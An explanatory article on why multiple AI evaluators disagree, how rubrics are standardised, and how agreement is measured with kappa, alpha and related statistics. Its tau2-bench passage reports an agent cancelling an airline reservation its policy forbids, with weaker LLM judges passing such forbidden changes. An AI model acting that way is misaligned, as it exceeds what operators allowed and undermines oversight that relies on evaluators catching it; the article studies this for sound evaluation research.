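# Conflicting feedback from multiple evaluators, and how evaluation rubrics are standardised

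## What is an evaluator, and when do two evaluators conflict?

An AI agent is a system that acts on a task and whose behaviour someone scores or corrects. The task may be a single question or a software project that takes hours. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. Developers cannot read everything an agent produces, so they leave much of the checking to evaluators. An evaluator is anything that returns a verdict on an agent's behaviour, which can be a pass or a fail, a score, a choice between two outputs, or a written comment.

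Developers often run several evaluators on the same output, since one that catches wrong facts may miss dangerous advice. When the verdicts differ, the developer has to decide what the agent should learn from them, and the right decision depends on why the evaluators disagree.

### Four kinds of evaluator

A program check is code that tests an output against a fixed rule, such as whether software passes its tests or a number matches the known answer. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to training on such checks, which are harder for agents to exploit than a learned scorer. However, many tasks have no result that code can test.

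A reward model is a neural network trained on human choices. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network learns from many of these choices to give any new response a number, which is higher for responses that annotators would probably have preferred.

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to grade another model's output. It may score one response alone, choose between two, or compare a response with a reference answer. Wolfe lists several known biases in LLM judges, such as favouring longer responses and their own writing.

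People are the slowest evaluators, and developers usually treat their ratings as the standard for checking the others. People also disagree with one another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates variation in human ratings into meaningful differences and error, and warns that a developer who ignores either can draw the wrong conclusion about an LLM judge.

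Many projects mix these kinds. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test for agents that browse websites, uses program checks for most goals and an LLM judge for two subjective ones. Several judges that grade the same output form a panel.

### Rubrics, and why developers adopted them

A judge can work from only an instruction to rate an answer from 1 to 10, but judges increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a written set of criteria, with a scale and often weights, that an evaluator uses to grade an output. A criterion is one requirement that an evaluator can judge separately. The scale sets the possible verdicts, from yes or no to several described levels, and the weight sets how much the criterion counts. Weights can be negative, as in the grading framework *Autorubric* (2026), so that an output loses points for a listed error.

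Rubrics came to AI from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, an evaluator gives one overall judgement; with an analytic rubric, a separate score on each dimension; and with an atomic rubric, yes-or-no answers to very small questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the atomic form in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had GPT-4o write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria each for about 20,000 medical prompts, and labelled every criterion by importance. An "essential" criterion had a weight of 1.0 and an "optional" one 0.3.

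A single rubric may need more than one kind of evaluator. In *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of rubrics, a program checks requirements such as word count, while an LLM judge assesses tone or depth of reasoning. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary program check can itself be treated as a rubric with one criterion.

Developers use rubrics because medical advice, essays and most other useful writing have no answer that code can check. They used to rely on reward models for such tasks, but Gunjal and colleagues note that these models reward length and formatting and need large numbers of comparisons. A preference also combines everything the annotator cared about into one choice, so if the annotator picks answer B, the developer cannot tell whether B won because it was safer or because it was shorter. Wolfe adds that safety teams often change their specifications, and every change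 would have required new preference data. A written list of criteria only needs editing. Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model judges outputs against written principles, was an early example of this approach.

There is evidence that rubrics make better rewards, but it somewhat overstates their benefit. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics supplied by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the reward was a 1-to-10 score from an LLM judge with no rubric, and 35.9% when the judge also had a rubric for the prompt. It scored 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer instead of a rubric, so a good part of the gain came from giving the judge any information specific to the question. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which favours a model trained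 on rubrics. On multiple-choice science questions, the rubric-trained model's advantage over the version trained without rubrics or reference answers was at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Developers have still adopted the approach. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of production models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, though the companies document only part of what they do. As a result, conflicts have become easier to see. A rubric gives separate verdicts on safety and brevity, while an annotator who chose between a safe answer and a short one did so without explaining the choice.

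### How a verdict reaches the agent

During training, the agent receives an evaluator's verdict as a reward. The agent produces several responses to each prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the evaluator scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring responses more likely. The effect carries over to later tasks. If there are several evaluators, a formula usually merges their scores before this adjustment, and the merged score doesn't show which of them objected.

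During a task, an agent receives the evaluator's verdict as text. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature of its agent service, describes a separate grader that compares the agent's work with a rubric and explains which criteria passed or failed. The agent reads the explanation and tries again. Its parameters don't change, so the correction lasts only while the text remains available to it. The agent can see which criterion each complaint concerns, and it may find two complaints that it cannot satisfy together.

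*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much of a written critique they keep, from the full text to a single number. Some methods fall in between. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent work that trains on critiques and numerical rewards together.

### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose someone with a cold asks an agent how much paracetamol an adult may take. The agent replies that the usual dose is one or two 500 mg tablets, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. It then adds two sentences on how the drug lowers a fever.

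Three LLM judges grade the reply. The accuracy judge passes it. The safety judge fails it, because many cold remedies also contain paracetamol and the reply has no warning against taking both. The brevity judge gives it 3 out of 5, because its rubric reserves the top score for answers that contain only what the user asked for.

Two evaluators conflict when they return different verdicts on the same criterion, or when their verdicts on different criteria call for incompatible changes. The first kind occurs when a second safety judge passes the reply that the first one failed. The second kind can arise even when the verdicts are compatible as descriptions, since a reply can be accurate, unsafe and a little long all at once. Those three verdicts conflict when they have to produce a single reward or a single revision, because the warning that would satisfy the safety judge adds more text that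 the user did not ask for.

Two terms from measurement theory help identify what has gone wrong. Reliability is whether a measurement gives the same result under the same conditions, and validity is whether it tracks what its user means to measure. For example, a safety judge that failed every reply without the words "see a doctor" would be perfectly reliable but would measure safety poorly.

### Where the conflict comes from

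The simplest possibility is chance. A safety judge that failed the paracetamol answer may pass it on a second run, because language models choose their words partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's most common verdict. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because these pairs were deliberately close in quality. The order of the two responses also changed at random between runs, so some of the reversals reflect a preference for whichever came first.

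Repeating an evaluation reduces the effect of random variation. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score student essays at least three times each, and found that averaging each judge's repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

A second brevity judge might score the paracetamol answer 2 where the first gave it 3. If the second judge scores about a point lower on nearly every answer, the two differ in severity, a stable tendency to score lower or higher than other judges. They may still rank all the answers identically. More runs will not close the gap, because each judge scores consistently from run to run.

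Judges can differ greatly in severity. On 977 Brazilian practice essays, Sunkavalli's harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, yet all twelve judges correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so correlation alone would not have revealed the difference. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes most of the variance in benchmark scores, under default settings, to stable offsets between judges.

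To correct for differences in severity, a developer can have the judges score a shared set of items that people have already scored, then adjust each judge's scale to match the human scores. In Sunkavalli's tests, this calibration removed the offset but not the disagreements that particular judges had over particular essays. A large gap between judges can include both. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a spread between three judges two to four times as wide as the spread between repeated runs of one judge. That rules out chance as the main cause, but it does not show how much of the spread a shift in scale would remove.

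Some of the disagreement that remains after calibration comes from judges reading the same words differently. Suppose the safety criterion asks for "the warnings the user needs". One judge counts the eight-tablet limit as such a warning, and another looks for a mention of other medicines. They will agree on most answers but disagree on those that give only the limit. Shifting all of one judge's scores would bring the two closer on those answers but create disagreement on others.

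Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a split of this kind among experts. Three examiners for the Thai bar and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 essay answers under the official regulation. Where the regulation specified how to grade, all of them gave similar scores. But it did not specify how to grade an answer that reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the LLM judges, 22 scored in or near the first two examiners' range, and none reproduced the third's stricter reading.

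Neither side was careless, so repeating the evaluation or shifting the scale would not help. Someone with authority over the criterion has to decide what it means and write that down. Adding more LLM judges and taking a vote would have produced a confident result here without resolving the legal question. Safety criteria seem prone to the same problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds judges that are fairly self-consistent but disagree substantially with one another, and concludes that different models share no common definition of safety.

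Finally, two judges can conflict even when each is consistent, their scales match and the wording is clear. In the paracetamol example, the agent can improve its brevity score by cutting the sentences about fever. But the safety criterion requires a warning that the user did not request, and the brevity criterion penalises anything the user did not request. No answer can earn full marks on both, even though both judges are applying their criteria correctly.

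Sometimes two criteria conflict because the rubric is badly drafted. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists self-contradiction among the faults of rubrics. If a brevity criterion conflicts with a need for warnings, the rubric's writer could exempt necessary warnings from it. Often, though, the two aims themselves compete. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of two responses to a question about how to get to campus. One names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option. The first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 when completeness has more weight, and the second wins by the same margin when concision does. A rubric that allows either weighting doesn't determine which response is better. The remedy is to state the trade-off in the rubric, for instance by fixing the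 weights or by ruling that no gain in brevity can make up for a failure on safety.

A more capable judge cannot make that decision for the developer. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models exact results on each criterion and told them explicitly to name no winner whenever the criteria conflicted. With step-by-step reasoning unavailable or switched off, the models named one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. Models that reasoned first broke an explicit rule of this kind only twice in 9,720 judgements. Reasoning therefore prevents most failures to follow a stated rule. But when the rubric stated no trade-off, GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, picked a winner without declaring the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 verified conflicts. A developer reading those verdicts would see no sign that the judge had filled a gap in the rubric.

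## How is agreement between evaluators measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which two evaluators give the same verdict. If two safety judges grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail and their verdicts match on 92, percent agreement is 92%.

The percentage of matching verdicts is hard to interpret, because some verdicts match by luck. Two judges who tossed coins would agree on about half of the answers. With three possible verdicts, random judges would agree on only a third, so a scale with fewer options raises the percentage even if the judges are no better. Chance agreement is also higher when one verdict is common. *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrates this with doctors who reviewed whether past caesarean sections were appropriate. Two reviewers who each approved 80% of cases at random would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 for joint approvals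 plus 0.2 × 0.2 for joint refusals).

### Cohen's kappa and the prevalence problem

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced the usual correction, which he called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For pass/fail verdicts, the agreement expected by chance is the product of the two judges' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

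The correction can change the picture completely. In both sets below, two judges split on eight answers, four each way.

| | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided set | 90 | 2 | 8 | 92% | 88.7% | 0.29 |
| Balanced set | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |

In the lopsided set, each judge passes 94 answers, so the expected agreement by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 88.7%. The judges' actual agreement is 3.3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 11.3. In the balanced set, it is 42 points above chance, out of a possible 50.

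In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called it a paradox that kappa can be low for judges who nearly always agree. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that the low value is justified, because a reliable judge has to tell good answers from bad ones, and agreement on the common verdict is weak evidence of that. In the lopsided set, each judge failed six answers, only two of which the other judge also failed. Artstein and Poesio show that when one verdict is rare, kappa is close to the share of one judge's rare verdicts that the other judge also gave, which here is two in six.

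Safety tests often resemble the lopsided set because almost every answer passes. Suppose a developer replaces one of the judges with a program that passes every answer. The program agrees with the remaining judge on 94 of 100 answers, more than the two real judges did, but kappa is 0. By percent agreement alone, the program would look better than the judge it replaced. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports a real example, in which one judge's refusal verdicts on translated answers matched 99.89% of the time but had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.00.

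Some evaluators use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high on skewed data. It sets the expected agreement on pass/fail verdicts at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of passes across both judges, so the correction for chance shrinks as passes become more common. AC1 is 0.91 for the lopsided set, but it is 0.94 for the pair that includes the program, so it is a poor choice for detecting a safety judge that never fails anything.

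When the data are skewed, kappa depends on very few answers. If the judges had agreed on failing one answer instead of two, and still disagreed on eight, kappa would be 0.16. If they had agreed on failing three, it would be 0.39. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.65 for the skewed set, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for the balanced one. So a low kappa on a safety test may mean that the judges can't recognise unsafe answers, or only that the test contains too few unsafe answers to show whether they can.

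Krippendorff, who devised another coefficient in this section, recommends a sample in which each verdict occurs often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. At a 6% failure rate, that requires about 1,400 answers. A developer can use a smaller sample by deliberately adding unsafe answers, but kappa then measures agreement on that mixture rather than on answers from ordinary use.

Reporting agreement on each verdict separately also helps, as *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) does alongside percent agreement and kappa. In the lopsided set, the two judges gave 188 pass verdicts between them, of which 180 matched (96%), and 12 fail verdicts, of which 4 matched (33%). These two percentages are more informative for a safety team than the overall agreement of 92% or the kappa of 0.29.

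### Larger panels, finer scales and missing scores

Cohen's kappa compares two judges. Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger panels in 1971. For each answer, his version calculates the share of all pairs of judges that agree. If two judges pass an answer and a third fails it, one pair in three agrees. The average over all answers is the observed agreement, and the expected agreement comes from the panel's pooled verdicts.

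Because of this pooling, Fleiss' kappa isn't quite an extension of Cohen's, which uses each judge's own pass rate. Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when a developer wants to know whether other judges would reach the same verdicts, because the pooled result doesn't depend on the habits of two particular judges. The choice rarely changes the result much. In their example, two people agree on 70% of items, and Cohen's kappa is 0.348 while the pooled version is 0.341.

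Both coefficients count every disagreement as equally bad. That suits pass/fail verdicts, but on a 1-to-5 scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Cohen's *Weighted kappa* (1968) allowed for this by giving each kind of disagreement its own weight. The choice of weights affects the result. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses linear weights, under which a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap. *RECOM* (2026), which studies automatic scoring of answers to Reddit questions, uses quadratic weights, under which a two-point gap counts four times as much.

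Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of judges:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average distance between two judges' scores for the same answer. The expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores in the whole dataset, whichever answers they belong to. The user chooses how to measure distance. For categories it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used a distance based on rank order for 3-point and 5-point scales and the 0-or-1 distance for pass/fail verdicts.

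*Beyond kappa*, a review by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), also covers the intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The "absolute agreement" version includes differences in severity between judges in the total variation. The "consistency" version leaves them out, so a constant gap between two judges doesn't lower it. If a report doesn't name the version, readers can't tell whether its intraclass correlation accounts for differences in severity.

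| Measure | Suitable verdicts | Judges | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Pass/fail or categories, next to a corrected figure | Two, or an average over pairs | Uses answers that both judges scored |
| Cohen's kappa | Pass/fail or unordered categories | Two | Uses answers that both judges scored |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades, such as 1 to 5 | Two | Uses answers that both judges scored |
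| Fleiss' kappa | Pass/fail or unordered categories | Two or more | Needs the same number of verdicts on every answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale with a suitable distance | Two or more | Uses every answer with at least two scores |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more | The standard calculation needs every judge to score every answer |

Alpha can be computed when scores are missing, but the gaps can still distort the result. If a judge refuses to grade the hardest answers, its agreement figure is based on the easier ones. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests whether rewording a prompt changes a judge's verdict, excludes refusals from its main figure and reports how many pairs of verdicts remain. It also compares judges on only the items that all of them answered, and recalculates the figure with every refusal counted as a disagreement. Treating refusals as ordinary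 verdicts would make a judge that refused everything look perfectly consistent.

### What correlation misses

Many studies report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks, and Kendall's is based on how often two judges put a pair of answers in the same order. All three can be high even when the judges give different scores.

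Suppose one judge scores 100 answers, giving 25 answers each a 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a second judge scores every answer one point higher. All three correlations and the consistency version of the intraclass correlation are 1. But percent agreement is 0, because the judges never give the same score. Alpha with squared distances is 0.67, and the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation is 0.72. If the pass mark is 4, the first judge passes 25 answers and the second passes 50.

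A developer who only wants to pick the best of several answers can ignore a constant gap between judges' scores, but one who applies a pass mark or compares scores from different judges can't.

Reporting both correlation and alpha can show why judges disagree. If correlation is high and alpha is low, the judges mostly differ in severity. *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, reports Spearman correlations nearly identical to alpha, including on metrics where the three judges agreed poorly (the lowest alpha was 0.42). So shifting one judge's scale would not remove most of that disagreement.

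*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses the two measures in sequence. A judge must first correlate well enough with human scores, then reach a kappa close to the one human annotators reach. The two measures are easily confused. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), for example, lists Cohen's kappa among its "correlation metrics".

### What counts as good agreement

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch (1977). Values up to 0.2 are "slight", up to 0.4 "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". The bands are the same whatever the task, the consequences of a wrong verdict, or the prevalence. By these labels, agreement is fair on the lopsided set and almost perfect on the balanced set, although the judges disagreed on eight answers in each.

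Other fields use different thresholds. Computational linguists adopted kappa after *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, a 1996 paper that recommended methods from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. In content analysis, values above 0.8 were considered good, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 supported only tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff had proposed the 0.67 threshold very cautiously and later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A 2002 textbook recommended 0.9 as the level everyone would accept. Depending on the convention, a kappa of 0.78 may therefore indicate substantial agreement, support only tentative conclusions, or be inadequate.

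Authors also apply the labels loosely. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgments, calls a kappa of 0.452 between an LLM judge and legal experts "substantial", though it is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. A label also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found "fair" agreement between LLM judges and an expert, then calculated confidence intervals and concluded that the scores were unreliable with only 30 documents.

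Comparing an agreement score with others from the same data is more useful than giving it a label. In *Judge's Verdict*, the human annotators' average kappa was 0.801, and an LLM judge counted as human-like if its kappa was within one standard deviation of that average. This comparison accounts for how hard the items are, although human agreement is an imperfect upper limit for a judge's score.

### What an agreement report should state

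Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, examine which of these statistics add information when a judge's verdicts are binary. They show that Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b (which corrects for ties), the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are then all equal. Ranking binary scores only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves the correlation unchanged, so Spearman's equals Pearson's. Kendall's formula reduces to the same expression. Reporting all five for pass/fail verdicts therefore gives no more evidence than reporting one, though they do differ on 1-to-5 scores.

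When a panel gives binary verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha equals Fleiss' kappa plus a correction for small samples. With three judges, 100 answers and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, the correction is about 0.001.

Cohen's kappa equals phi when the judge and the human pass the same share of answers, and is closer to zero when they don't. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the gap between the two to measure how far the judge's pass rate has drifted from the human's. In their example, however, the human passes 50% of answers and the judge 60%, but phi is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400, a gap of only 0.008, so it is simpler to compare the pass rates directly.

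Neither coefficient shows the direction of a judge's errors. In that example, the judge passes 20 answers that the human failed and fails 10 that the human passed. Swapping the two numbers leaves accuracy, kappa and phi unchanged, but for a safety judge, passing 20 unsafe answers is much worse than failing 20 safe ones. The full table of counts shows how many errors of each kind the judge made. It also allows the judge's scores to be corrected later. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a judge's two error rates, estimated from human-labelled examples, to remove the bias from its scores.

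Agreement also depends on how the developer counts "cannot assess" answers. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 verdicts in which the judge and the human each give that answer 20 times. If the developer drops every item on which either abstained, 70 remain and kappa is 0.416. If "cannot assess" counts as a fail, kappa is 0.394, and if it stays a separate verdict, kappa is 0.370. The three figures measure different things. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, counts "satisfied" as 1 and both of its other verdicts as 0, for humans and judges alike. Sometimes the option makes no difference, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), where no LLM judge ever chose it.

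With rubrics, a developer must also decide how to combine the criteria when measuring agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine an easy criterion that 80% of answers meet, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that 5% meet, with a kappa of 0.2. The average is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa above 0.8. Pooling combines mostly positive verdicts with mostly negative ones, so the total is more evenly split and the correction for chance is smaller. If the hard criterion concerns safety, a developer who sees only the pooled figure will miss the low kappa on safety.

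Their checklist has eleven items:

1. Name the scale: binary, pairwise, ordered, continuous, or categories with an option to abstain.
2. For binary verdicts, report at most one of the five equivalent coefficients.
3. Report accuracy together with Cohen's kappa.
4. Give the table of counts, or at least precision (how many of the judge's passes were right) and recall (how many true passes it found).
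5. Mark a coefficient as unavailable when every verdict on a criterion is the same, and give the counts.
6. State how each figure treats abstentions, ties and invalid outputs.
7. Report how often these occur.
8. If the figure excludes them, report the share of items that remain.
9. For three or more categories, state how much each kind of disagreement counts.
10. Say whether the figure pools all verdicts, averages over criteria, or compares one overall verdict per answer.
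11. For a panel, give one main agreement statistic and a table of counts for each judge.

Papers still differ on the fifth item. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports an undefined kappa as 0, which a reader could mistake for chance-level agreement. Han and Kim, who follow the checklist, report undefined values as missing.

Rao and Callison-Burch based the list partly on an audit of 24 papers about LLM judges. The audit supports their complaint about abstentions and ties, since hardly any of the papers presented how they handled these as a deliberate choice. It gives less support to the warning about duplicate coefficients, because the papers that reported several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the coefficients measure different things.

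Rao and Callison-Burch also acknowledge that the checklist treats the human labels as reliable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many rating tasks make people choose one rating even when they think several are reasonable. Two people who would both accept a 3 or a 4 may then record different scores, and every statistic in this section would count that as disagreement.

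## How often do automated evaluators disagree, and why?

Published rates of disagreement vary widely. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six LLM judges agreed 99.8% of the time on whether an agent had refused to give advice on subjects such as finance. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), an LLM judge and a benchmark's own scoring agreed on only 56.2% of 2,160 customer-service conversations. Much of the difference between these rates comes from the information each evaluator had and what it had to decide.

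### A cancelled reservation

Im used tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The agent talks with a customer simulated by another language model and can read and change records in a database. A written policy states which changes it may make. In many tasks, the right response is to refuse.

In one airline conversation, the customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im's evaluators each had different information about what had happened:

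- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with a stored correct answer. The reservation should still be there, so the conversation fails.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the log of database calls. It has neither the correct answer nor the policy, and it passes the conversation.
- A second version of the same judge also receives the full policy.
- A small program that Im calls the boundary evaluator compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one. Here the task called for none, so the program reports a "premature commitment".

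Im ran 90 tasks three times for each combination of two agent models and four settings, which produced the 2,160 conversations. The LLM judge graded every conversation twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, so random variation in its verdicts explains very little of its disagreement with the benchmark.

When the judge and the benchmark disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's scoring failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. The judge passed about 96% of all conversations, so it would have matched the benchmark on 53% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.07. The judge's leniency also raises its agreement with itself, but the kappa between its two runs is still about 0.8.

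The boundary evaluator fell between the two, agreeing with the benchmark on 76.1% of conversations and with the judge on 78.2%. The cancelled reservation is among the 20.1% of conversations that only the judge passed. Another 23.0% failed only the benchmark's scoring. In many of these, the agent probably made a change that the task called for but got the details wrong, which neither the judge nor the boundary evaluator would detect.

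To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict or the stored answers. For each conversation, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and decided correctly whether to change the database. They then met to settle their disagreements. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations.

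On the first question, the benchmark's scoring matched the human labels 81.8% of the time, the boundary evaluator 76.6% and the judge 58.4%. The judge did only 1.6 percentage points better than a rule that answered "yes" every time, which would have scored 56.8%. In 39.9% of conversations, the judge passed work that the annotators had failed, and in 1.8% it failed work that they had passed.

The annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. The judge passed all 11, both with and without the policy. Im suspected that the judge had missed evidence because its input cut long conversations short, and repeated the test with full transcripts. The judge then passed 10 without the policy and all 11 with it.

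### What the policy document changed

Im also tried two stronger models from the same company, using full transcripts. The table covers the 11 forbidden changes and the 55 conversations that the annotators judged correct on all three questions.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
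| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy made no real difference to the two weaker judges. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It tested five models on whether conduct complied with a given rule, and many of their correct verdicts barely changed after the researchers deleted the rule, replaced it or reversed its meaning. The models depended on the rule much more when it alone decided the outcome. A weak judge may likewise be grading how competent a conversation looks, with or without the policy.

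GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, did respond to the policy. It caught every forbidden change, but it also marked 40 of the 55 correct conversations as failures. It failed at least 91 of the 120 conversations in the sample, and an evaluator that fails that many would catch most violations even if it couldn't recognise them. Its agreement with the annotators on whether the agent had handled the request correctly fell from 73.7% to 58.0%.

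The results don't show why the judge became so strict. It may have applied a different standard from the annotators, who counted a conversation as compliant if its final state complied, even when the agent had made and corrected a mistake. A judge that checked every clause of the policy could reasonably fail the same conversation.

The annotators adopted that standard because they could not agree on compliance themselves. They first agreed on 65.0% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.317. After they adopted the final-state rule and relabelled everything, they agreed on 74.2%, but kappa was 0.306 because both annotators answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. None of the four evaluators in the main experiment did better on this question than a rule that always answered "compliant".

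The boundary evaluator did well on forbidden changes because it had the one fact the judges lacked, which was whether the task called for a change. A company would have to supply that fact for each type of request. The evaluator also does not check what a change contains. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators found the wrong decision about the database. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change that was due, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

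Comparing final states can miss policy violations. Im cites *Near-Miss* (2026), in which Rabinovich and colleagues studied the same airline tasks and found that 8 to 17% of database changes broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

Missing information can also make an evaluator too strict. In some of Im's runs, a verifier checked each change before the agent could make it. The verifier rejected one agent's legitimate change to a shop order five times, mostly because it saw nothing confirming the order's status. The status was in the record, but it began at character 950, and the verifier received only the first 800 characters. The change never went through. The benchmark's scoring failed the conversation, but the LLM judge passed it.

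The verifier had no significant effect on forbidden changes overall. Without it, agents made them in 11.1% of conversations (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop). A judge in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) erred in the same direction as the verifier, calling every claim unsupported when it had to check them against a source it had not received.

Im's test was narrow, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. All the judges came from one company, only 11 forbidden changes were confirmed, and the two annotators were Im and a colleague. But the finding that the weaker judges missed forbidden changes does not depend on labels settled after disagreement. The annotators agreed from the start on 10 of the 11 cases, and GPT-4.1-mini passed all 10 both with and without the policy.

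### The criteria that divide judges most

Evaluators disagree even when given the same information. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers, all written by GPT-4o-mini, and asked six yes-or-no questions about each. Of these answers, 300 were to requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score. Another 56 were to requests involving more obvious harm, such as violence, crime or self-harm.

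The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between the judges on the English answers, with percent agreement in brackets. An alpha of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Question | Advice and decisions | Obvious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
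| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The judges agreed well on refusals of harmful requests, which are usually clear from the wording of the answer. They agreed least on whether advice was safe and whether answers to harmful requests were culturally sensitive. Results were similar in other languages. For the safety of advice, alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01 in English, Arabic, Hindi and Telugu. The published rows for advice in French and Farsi are identical, probably because of a copying error.

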